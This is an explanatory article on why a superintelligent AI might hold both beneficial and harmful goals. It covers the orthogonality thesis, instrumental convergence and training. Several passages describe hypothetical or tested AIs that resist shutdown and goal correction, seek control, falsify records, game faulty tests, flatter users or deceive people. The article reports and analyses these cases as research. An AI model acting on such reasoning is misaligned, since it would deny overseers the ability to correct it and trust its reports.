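# Misaligned objectives in superintelligent AI: why a highly capable system may hold both beneficial and harmful goals

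## What it means for an AI to have mixed goals

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. None exists yet, and definitions differ slightly. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term only for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

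Much AI safety research concerns what goals a superintelligent system would pursue. Those goals might be benevolent, hostile, or mixed, meaning that some benefit people and others harm them. A system with mixed goals could be very good both at curing diseases and at taking away people's say over their own treatment. Mixed goals could arise because the system's designers described what they wanted imperfectly, or because training produced something other than what they described.

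### Goals, proxies and misalignment

CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats a system as having a goal if it consistently acts in ways that lead to a particular outcome, even in situations that are new to it. The system need not have feelings or wishes. A robot that finds its way to a charging station in an unfamiliar building has a goal in this sense. Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of improving its health statistics. That AI also has a goal if it still finds some way to shorten waiting times when faced with a new hospital or an unusual flu season.

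A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The city's AI might seek a larger budget to hire nurses, and hire nurses to have fewer sick residents. If the chain of reasons stops there, having fewer sick residents is the final goal and the other two are instrumental. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any final goal could be combined with more or less any level of intelligence, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.

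The specified objective is what the designers write down or reward in training. The city wants healthy residents, but health is hard to measure, so the designers reward the AI when clinics record fewer illnesses. The number of recorded illnesses is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. It works tolerably well until the AI finds that closing clinics lowers the number faster than treating people does. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. CeSIA gives the everyday example of recommendation algorithms that promote polarising or harmful material because their designers reward watch time and such material keeps people watching.

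Learned goals are the ones the trained system in fact pursues, and they can differ from the specified objective even when that objective is exactly right. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to a fictional scenario about AI in 2027, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top right corner. They had rewarded it for reaching the cheese, but in training "reach the cheese" and "go to the corner, then look for cheese" had earned the same score, and the network had learned the wrong one. The city's AI could go wrong in the same way. If illness fell in training every time the health department got more money, the AI might come to pursue larger budgets for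 their own sake. Nobody would notice until a larger budget failed to improve health. More generally, Rendall and colleagues point out that trainers reward what a system does but largely don't know why it does it, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its designers or people at large want. Even a slight mismatch counts. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It would therefore be neither surprising nor very informative to learn that a superintelligence was misaligned to some degree. The important questions are which parts of its goals are misaligned, by how much, and what the system can do to pursue them.

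### Three forms of mixed goals

In the simplest case, a system has separate final goals, one good for people and one bad, and trades them off. Kokotajlo calls this a weighted compromise and compares it to a person who balances career and family against giving to charity. The city's AI might value both the residents' health (*H*) and its own control over the health department (*C*). Suppose it always picks the action that makes 0.9*H* + 0.1*C* as large as possible. Most daily decisions don't affect its control, so the AI will usually look devoted to public health. But it will give up a unit of health whenever it gains more than nine units of control in return. A heavy weight on the good goal therefore protects people only while the system can't make large gains on the other goal, and a superintelligence could achieve much more than today's systems. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for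 the extreme case, in which a system could achieve enough of some other goal to outweigh, by its own standards, the badness of disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reason to expect such systems.

A single good goal can also be mixed if part of it is missing or wrongly defined. An AI that values long lives but not consent may confine smokers to their homes. If it takes "healthy" to mean "without a diagnosis", it may discourage doctors from diagnosing. Kokotajlo categorizes such goals as unintended versions of what the designers wrote or meant, and gives the example of an instruction always to be honest. The instruction may not settle whether a technically true but misleading statement counts as honest. If a looser reading earns better ratings in training, the system may adopt it and follow the rule in the wrong sense.

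The remaining possibility is a drive that does good in some situations and harm in others. Kokotajlo calls this an if-else compromise, in which the system pursues one goal when some condition holds and a different goal when it does not. The city's AI might work for patients for most of the year but hide outbreaks in the weeks before the city publishes its annual figures. A weighted compromise would produce different behaviour. Kokotajlo describes a corporation that maximises profit but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck nearby. If it were balancing profit against disaster relief, it would also send money to distant disasters and prepare for local ones in advance, and it does neither. The maze network also fits the if-else pattern, since it goes for the cheese only once it is near the corner. Some researchers expect this to be the normal result of training. *The behavioral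 selection model for predicting AI motivations* reports their view that reward "chisels" a combination of context-dependent patterns into an AI. If they are right, an AI's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about how it will behave in situations that have not been tested.

These forms are not always distinct. An AI that values health and ignores consent acts exactly like one that has both values but gives consent a weight of zero. The forms can also occur together. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3, the scenario's imaginary AI, which can do all the work of a research engineer. They gave if-else compromises 80%, 90% and 80%; weighted compromises 40%, 90% and 80%; and an unintended version of the written or intended goals 70%, 40% and 50%. The possibilities overlap, so the figures can add up to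 more than 100%. These are guesses about a system that falls short of superintelligence, and the forecasters call themselves extremely uncertain. Still, all three thought some kind of mixture more likely than a system that simply had the goals in its written specification (25%, 5% and 40%).

### Harm as a side effect, as a means and as the thing wanted

Whatever form a system's goals take, a useful way to test how they lead to harm is to ask what would happen to the system's plan if the victims escaped unhurt.

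Suppose the city's AI diverts a river to supply new hospitals, and villages downstream lose their water. The harm is a side effect and requires no hostility, since the hospitals would run just as well if the villagers found another source of water. Rendall and colleagues, who regard this as the most important concern about superintelligence, quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes the same mechanism on a global scale. Industry built by AIs could kill people by boiling the oceans or by taking the biosphere apart for energy and material, if keeping people alive required a greater sacrifice than the AIs were motivated to make.

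Suppose the AI wants a vaccine quickly and secretly infects ten thousand residents to test one. The plan works only if the residents get sick, so the harm is a means to the AI's goal. Thorstad quotes a version of this case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Its final goal is excellent, but it doesn't value anything else people care about. A system whose only final goal is good may therefore still set out to hurt people.

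Thorstad does not find the story convincing as a forecast. Language models, unlike a program with one hard-coded instruction, show a good deal of moral understanding. When Thorstad put the cancer case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused to consider infecting people and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to see the purpose of its instructions. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do after long training that rewarded it for finding cures, because a system can understand a value without giving it much weight.

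An AI can also want harm for its own sake. Imagine that training penalised the city's AI each time a resident ignored medical advice, and that the AI came to want such residents to fare badly, as an end in itself. It would withhold treatment from them even when treatment was free and would have improved the statistics. Redwood Research mentions that AIs might develop preferences about people because people are a salient part of what they encounter in training. It considers an active wish to kill people unlikely to be a large factor, though not a negligible one.

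An action is directly harmful here when the harm is either a means to a goal or the goal itself. Philosophers have long drawn nearly the same distinction in the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this doctrine, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means to that end would not be. One can use the distinction without accepting the moral claim. The villagers are just as thirsty when their thirst is a side effect, but the AI has no reason to stop them from finding another well. It has strong reason to stop its trial subjects from leaving the city or taking an antidote. Simple precautions may therefore be enough against side effects, but they are much less likely to be enough against a system whose plan depends on the harm.

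Some cases are hard to classify. If the AI moves chronically ill people out of the city to improve its figures, their departure serves the plan but their later decline does not. On the philosopher Warren Quinn's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, harm is direct if it comes at least partly from the agent deliberately involving the victims in something to further its purpose. By that standard the expulsions are directly harmful, which seems right.

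### Instrumental convergence

A system can have harmful aims that are not among its final goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals favour the same few instrumental ones. Bostrom argues that a system can usually do more for its goal if it is still running tomorrow, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. It also has a reason to resist changes to its final goal, because it would stop working towards the old goal once it had a new one. And it has a reason to gather more energy, computing power and materials, because they help with nearly everything. Even a modest goal may set no limit on the resources a system uses. An AI that had to make just 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count if it had no better use for them. Harming people could become a means to a system's goal, either because they might threaten it or because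 they are physical resources. The final goal need not be bad. If the city's AI sincerely pursued a slightly wrong definition of health, it would have a reason to stop officials from correcting the definition, because the correction would make things worse by its own standard.

Researchers disagree about how much can be predicted from the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea but proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The idea is therefore of little predictive use in many situations, though it is more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad objects that agents may not pursue a thing that would be useful to them, let alone to a catastrophic degree, because they have several goals.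 Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but Thorstad would still not rob a bank. This objection is especially strong for a system with mixed goals, since its good goals might hold it back, though the calculation for health and control suggests that they would stop doing so if the system could gain enough control.

### Kinds of evidence

Superintelligence "remains only a theoretical possibility", as Rendall and colleagues write, so researchers cannot settle these questions by observing one. They rely instead on philosophical argument, mathematical models, experiments on trained models, the record of deployed systems, and surveys of experts. Philosophical arguments and mathematical models can address superintelligence directly, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions. Experiments and deployment records involve real systems, but these are all less capable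 than a superintelligence and may have acquired their goals quite differently. Surveys measure the expectations of informed people who have never observed a superintelligence.

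## Philosophical arguments on whether intelligence brings good goals

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold that more or less any final goal can go with great intelligence, so a superintelligence could keep a bad or partly bad goal indefinitely. They deny that anyone can count on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is good and then pursue it. If such systems were bound to do so, mixed goals would be temporary, because a system would correct its designers' mistakes as it became more capable.

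### From Hume to Bostrom

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A person who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. On Hume's view, reasoning can show people how to get what they want, but it can't make them want it. Hume also noticed that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Arbital's reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* applies this observation to AI. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a purely factual question. A system could answer every such question correctly, and always carry out the plan that would produce the most paperclips, without considering what ought to happen.

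Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, contains a similar division. In the standard theory a rational agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. *P* is the probability of each outcome if the agent does *a*, and *U* is the value the agent gives it. Better information and reasoning improve *P* but don't change *U*. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that AI researchers adopted this model, in which *U* stays fixed however good the system becomes at maximising it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, finds the orthogonality thesis already implicit in a 2008 chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and credits Bostrom with first stating it formally.

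### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A system can use that skill to pursue any goal. The same abilities would let it stop a malaria outbreak or start one. Bostrom therefore pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible agent at every point.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A system can be said to have a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, and that connection may require some intelligence. A highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It may still be very hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal,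 including the goal of respecting people.

One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that great intelligence might bring moral beliefs that motivate a system without any prior desire. Hume held that beliefs cannot do this, but Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or its inner workings might be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

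Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is all "intelligence" means in the thesis.

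This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but a critic may reply that it leaves out the most important part of intelligence. Arbital answers that a system able to outthink everyone and rebuild the solar system is just as dangerous whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. That seems right about the danger, but it leaves open whether a system could become that capable without also acquiring the part of intelligence that the definition leaves out.

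### Three claims that share a name

People use "orthogonality" for at least three different claims, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim is that superintelligent minds with bad or pointless goals are possible. Arbital supports it with a thought experiment in which aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. An intelligent mind can therefore do the necessary reasoning, and some possible mind would do the same reasoning unpaid because it wants paperclips.

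A stronger claim is that a mind that values paperclips need be no more complicated, and no less capable, than a mind with sensible goals. This would be false if the mind could keep valuing paperclips only because a blind spot hid how pointless they are, and if the same blind spot made it worse at physics. Arbital does not claim that every design suits every goal. For example, AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, can be made to care about its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, but would be hard to adapt to care about diamonds in the outside world.

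The strongest claim is that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the AIs people actually build, so knowing how intelligent a system is would not help predict its goals. Neither Bostrom nor Arbital argues for this. The claim would be false if, for example, developers took much more care over the goals of their most capable systems than over those of weaker ones.

Different arguments for AI risk need claims of different strength. The mere possibility of a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence is enough to rebut the view that a superintelligence is certain to be benevolent. But possibility alone is a poor reason to expect harm, since a fair coin could also land heads a hundred times in a row. An argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be as formidable as one with the right goals needs the stronger claim that bad goals do not put a system at a disadvantage.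 If they did, systems with bad goals would tend to lose out to systems with good ones.

None of the three is enough to show that a superintelligence will *probably* have harmful goals. Suppose 80% of moderately capable AIs had decent goals. If intelligence and goals were uncorrelated, 80% of superintelligent AIs would too. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if training also picks goals more or less at random from a huge range, most of it bad for people. Whether training does this depends on how developers make AIs, not on the nature of intelligence.

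### Judging a new goal by the old one

The main reason to doubt that a system would eventually give up bad goals is that it has to judge any change of goal by its present goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better aim. Since its goal is still to make paperclips, it will choose whichever option leads to more of them, and that will nearly always be to keep its present goal.

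*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) gives a more familiar example. Suppose you play for a football team and want it to win. If your goal changed, you might join the other side and make your old team less likely to win, so by your current goal the change is a bad idea. Even a full understanding of why other people support the other team would give you no reason to switch. Similarly, an AI could know exactly what morality requires and have no motive to adopt it as a goal.

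The argument also applies to mixed goals, so a mostly good system would not necessarily remove its bad goal. The city's AI, for example, weighs health against control as 0.9*H* + 0.1*C*. Suppose it could delete its desire for control, and expects *H* = 100 and *C* = 0 if it does, but *H* = 95 and *C* = 60 if it does not. By its present weights, deleting the desire scores 90 and keeping it scores 91.5. It therefore keeps the desire, even though it gives health nine times as much weight as control.

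Bostrom mentions some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or discard part of its goals because storing that part takes too many resources. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as a desire to become compassionate. Such a goal could lead a system with mixed goals to remove its harmful ones. Häggström adds a case in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would agree for the sake of the paperclips.

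The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable than office supplies and change its mind. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than to maximise paperclips. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals such as maximising paperclips, which is part of what the critics dispute.

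### Could a superintelligence reconsider what it wants?

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but more of it. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal someone has supplied. They accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two can be combined.

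Müller and Cannon illustrate their point with games. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and they are harmless because they never consider anything outside the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take a wider view and think about its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. People also take a wider view, as when an adult playing chess with a small child realises that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program which, according to those who fear it, could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly could not realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this line between accessible and inaccessible thoughts arbitrary.

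Dung answers that nobody needs to draw it. A superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner in the world and write the best papers on ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and a system whose only final goal is to win at Go has no motive to act on its ethical conclusions. Häggström makes a related point about the forbidden thoughts. If "more important" means more important by the program's own standard, then nothing is more important than winning, and a very intelligent system will avoid believing otherwise. If it means more important by some human standard, the program can agree that something is more important than winning and still keep trying to win.

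Müller and Cannon had considered a reply of this kind. They accept that moral insight without moral motivation might be possible, but say that this needs its own argument, especially since people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Dung offers two explanations for why AIs might not do the same. Perhaps humans' real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either. Or perhaps humans are different, because the goals of many current AIs come from a process independent of their reasoning. The first explanation is not very persuasive, because hunger strikers put a cause above food. The second is better, but it depends on how people build superintelligence.

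On balance, the line that Müller and Cannon object to does not look arbitrary, because a system with one fixed goal would broaden what it considers when, and only when, that served the goal. Their objection is stronger against a system that, like most people, has several vague goals.

### Goals that have to be learned

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might become ethical by itself. Even the goal "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the AI has used up all the paper. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so a system with a goal of any complexity must learn what its goal is.

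Here Petersen faces a puzzle that goes back to Hume. Learning requires a standard of correctness, but any standard a system used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Yet people seem able to correct their final goals. When Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value good cheer over money, most readers think that his values have changed and that he is better for it. Petersen suggests that the standard is overall coherence, meaning how well someone's aims and beliefs fit together, which can guide reasoning about goals without being another goal.

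Petersen next argues that a coherent plan relies on one's future self to carry it out. Software can be copied, split and merged, which blurs the boundary between a future self and somebody else. A system that plans coherently must therefore care about whichever successors continue its project, whether or not they count as the same individual. Petersen then applies the same reasoning to predecessors. The human designers are the AI's predecessors in the same project, so to work out its own goal the AI will have to consider what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that people could use. Their aims in turn grew out of other people's aims. An AI that tries to make all of these aims cohere is doing something very close to ethics.

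The backward step is the hardest to accept, because a system can know where its goals came from without adopting the aims behind them. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Coherence alone does not ensure good goals either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Dung's point that a system has no reason to revise its final goal is less of a problem for Petersen, who denies that the goal is definite to begin with. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30%, and excluded systems with goals simple enough to specify exactly. Petersen wrote that "we would still be in serious trouble" if someone could define a paperclip down to its alloy and dimensions.

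### Knowledge and moral improvement

Some critics appeal to experience instead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, argues that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can no longer see education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. As Dung recounts, Aaronson points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception, but most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out. The philosopher Peter Railton, also discussed by Dung, adds evidence from psychology that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. This suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, a system that developed great general intelligence would tend to develop moral sensitivity too.

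Dung replies that even if this is true, a superintelligence with bad goals remains possible, and that a system can be sensitive to moral considerations without being moved by them. The first point is correct but helps little in judging what is likely. Railton and Aaronson are best read as attacking the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, and their evidence carries some weight against that claim.

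It is hard to say how much. Many of the scientists who fled, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger themselves, so their departure is not purely a sign of moral insight. All of them had also grown up among other people and cared about some of them. Education may improve people by showing them what their existing sympathies require. An AI without such sympathies would gain the knowledge without becoming better, though an AI with some concern for people might also improve. Aaronson has since moved some way towards the pessimists. In a post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he admits that he failed to see as far ahead as they did and announces a debate with Soares about orthogonality.

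### Moral truths that motivate

A more ambitious objection combines several positions in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Internalism is the view that sincerely judging that you ought to do something is enough to motivate you, at least somewhat, to do it. If realism is true and people or machines can discover the moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them. If internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them.

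Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that, if it holds in full, most of the case for stable bad goals fails. He doubts that it does, but points out that uncertainty about it should lower one's estimate of the danger, though not to zero. For example, if the combination had a 20% chance of being true and would remove the danger entirely, a 10% risk of catastrophe would fall to 8%.

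Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be good for people. Suppose the true morality required as much pleasure as possible in the universe. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the system would have a moral reason to replace them with something more efficient. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once proposed a compromise for this case, in which humanity would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure.

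In reply to this objection, Dung notes that internalists don't usually deny that amoralists exist. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists say that the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone. Dung calls this "not comforting", since internalism affects only how we describe such a system and doesn't show that nobody could build it.

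The reply succeeds against internalism as most philosophers define it. Arbital describes a less common version that does contradict the orthogonality thesis, because it holds that every being that understands what is right must be motivated by it. Suppose a system predicts everything people will say and think about morality and remains unmoved. Defenders of this version must either say that the system still doesn't understand morality, which makes no difference to its behaviour, or say that its indifference must make it less capable in some way, which is a claim about the world that could turn out to be false.

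### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the views of 1,785 philosophers surveyed in 2020. Dung reports the answers of metaethics specialists separately. The figures count everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view, and respondents could choose more than one.

| View | All respondents | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.07% | 65.35% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.12% | 25.88% |
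| Internalism about moral motivation | 41.01% | 41.18% |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 39.33% | 44.80% |

Externalists hold that a person can sincerely judge that something is right without being motivated to do it. Opinion is fairly unsettled. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* shows that 11.69% of respondents were undecided and 6.30% thought the question too unclear to answer. In a like-for-like comparison with a 2009 survey, support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%, while support for internalism, the opposing view, fell from 34.91% to 29.63%.

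Moral realism is therefore the majority view, but the objection also requires internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about a quarter of philosophers would hold both (0.62 × 0.41 ≈ 0.25). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. Even fewer would combine realism with the unusual kind of internalism that conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom also seems to have been wise not to rely on Hume, since only 30.63% of respondents favoured a Humean account of practical reason, compared with 38.74% for an Aristotelian one.

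### Values that come with intelligence

The philosophers' paperclip maximiser has its goal from the start and acquires intelligence separately. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real intelligence can't develop that way. Living things must constantly maintain and rebuild themselves, so some things are good for them and others bad. Natural selection has given them quick ways to tell the difference. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. These built-in values protect the animal and also direct its attention to what matters.

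An intelligence without such values would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts and possible consequences matter to a decision. Heylighen argues that the possibilities multiply so fast that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function over them, so a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is easy to imagine but impossible in practice. Language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing, which teaches them what people find relevant and what people value. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, and that the real task is to make sure they intelligently apply the values they have learned.

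This is the type of argument Dung had asked for. Dung writes that to undermine the thesis, a critic must show that certain abilities can't be had or learned without certain final goals. Dung's evidence for the thesis comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it. Developers can train systems to excel at almost any reward they choose, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because that collects points. Dung treats the reward as the system's final goal, which is too simple because learned goals can differ from the specified objective. But the maze network supports the same conclusion, since it navigated well towards the wrong place. Dung admits that it is an open question whether a superintelligence's wide-ranging abilities could be trained with as wide a variety of rewards.

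Heylighen is probably right that a capable system needs a good sense of what is relevant, but it need not share the values of the people it learned from. A con artist knows very well what is important to the victim without caring about it. A system can also be dangerous without calculating exactly, since approximation can be enough. Chess programs cannot examine every possible game, yet they beat all human players. And if AIs do absorb values from human writing, which contains cruelty and vanity as well as kindness, Heylighen's account is a reason to expect mixed values in an AI.

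### What the thesis permits

If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence could value health alone, control alone, or a nine-to-one mix of the two. It could also be wholly benevolent. Bostrom says that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. The claim about ease is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the thesis. Petersen's questions about staples suggest that even apparently simple goals can be hard to specify.

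Mixed goals would also be a natural result if the critics were partly right. Dung notes that on many internalist views, moral judgement provides some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. If such a view is true and applies to AIs, a superintelligence built with a harmful goal would acquire a moral motive when it learned what is right, but it would also keep the harmful goal. It would become wholly good only if the moral motive always outweighed that goal.

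Häggström reports an intermediate possibility, suggested by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads superintelligent systems towards a limited number of stable sets of goals. Developers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would need to start a system close enough to a good set. Some of the stable sets might contain both beneficial and harmful goals. The orthogonality thesis does not determine how likely any of these outcomes is. Bostrom suggests judging this by looking at who builds a system, what they want it to do and whether they can give it the goal they have in mind.

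## How training could leave good and harmful goals in one system

Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Training can therefore easily leave a superintelligence with a mixture of good and harmful goals, which may be more likely than pure benevolence or pure malice.

Developers of language models begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They later use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one writes a goal into the network at any point. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats the trained system as a collection of patterns that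 gain influence when they lead to rewarded behaviour, whatever they might lead to in other situations.

Suppose the city's AI trains on 100 situations, of which 95 reward treating patients well and five reward falsifying records. An AI that cares only about patients collects 95 rewards. One that openly wants patients to suffer collects five at most. One that cares about patients but also likes impressive figures, and falsifies records when that earns the reward, collects all 100. This training therefore favours an AI with both good and harmful goals over an AI with only one kind.

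An AI that secretly wanted something harmful, and behaved well so that the city would put it in charge, would also collect all 100 rewards. So would an AI that wanted only reward. A wholly good AI is also possible, because many models probably finish training without ever coming across the loopholes. Training scores alone don't show which kind of system emerges. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release.

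### Four routes to a mixture

Training could most directly produce mixed goals through a reward that is right in most cases and wrong in some. The behavioral selection model gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a program that rates its work. Some of the tests contain errors. An agent that wants only correct code will score lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests and tailors its work to the rating program. The intended goal may still survive, along with a few weaker, unintended motives that guide the agent where the intended goal alone would lose reward. The agent would then mostly want to write good code but also be slightly inclined to cheat.

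Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar has already happened with flattery. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book, argues that training data does not clearly separate "do what's genuinely helpful" from "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". Developers often rewarded models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter. This impulse does little damage with most users, but it can be dangerous with someone close to psychosis.

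A system can also come to want a means for its own sake. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning for winter, and a few studies suggest that they fail to recover more than 70% of what they hide. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. Yudkowsky and Soares use both cases to show that an instinct for a useful step is easier to produce than an understanding of what the step is for. Under the behavioral selection model, machine training might have a similar bias because acting on a drive is faster than working out each time why the action is useful.

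For an AI, the useful steps could include gaining knowledge, power or resources, which Kokotajlo lists among the things a system might come to value for their own sake. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) mentions an intrinsic drive for power or survival as one possible explanation of tests in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown, but the models may only have been trying to finish their task. Not every unintended want is dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to human hunger, which is not a moral motive but is easy to satisfy. On this account, an AI's wants become dangerous when escaping its developers' control is the best way to satisfy them.

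A model that learns to predict novels, sermons and abusive forum posts can imitate both the decent and the vicious people in them. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that a pretrained model could still play a character like Sydney, the erratic early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, even if it had memorised a document about good values word for word. Later training makes some characters more likely to appear but does not necessarily remove the others. Sometimes it accidentally strengthens a bad one, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model to do one narrow bad task makes it behave badly more broadly.

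Developers may reward patience and honesty in one stage of training and passing automated tests in another. *Selective breeding* suggests that laboratories may have to alternate between the two, because training on the tests can damage the character they have built. The behavioral selection model implies that if developers use only a handful of reward systems, an AI could earn the highest reward by having a separate motive for each. Testing before release should remove many bad motives, since developers can retrain or discard a model that misbehaves, but it does not remove motives that have no visible effect during tests.

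These routes make a mixture of good and harmful goals plausible, but they don't show how large or how harmful the bad part would be. Wanting to pass faulty tests, for example, is much less harmful than wanting to control a city.

### The analogy with evolution

Many arguments about how much of a system's goals would be harmful start from human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, but humans came to want many other things, such as sweet food, friendship and beauty. MIRI emphasises that the standard of selection was simple and exact, so the mismatch did not come from a badly written objective. Genes could make sweetness pleasant much more easily than they could give an animal the concept of a healthy diet. The resulting taste for sugar was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food.

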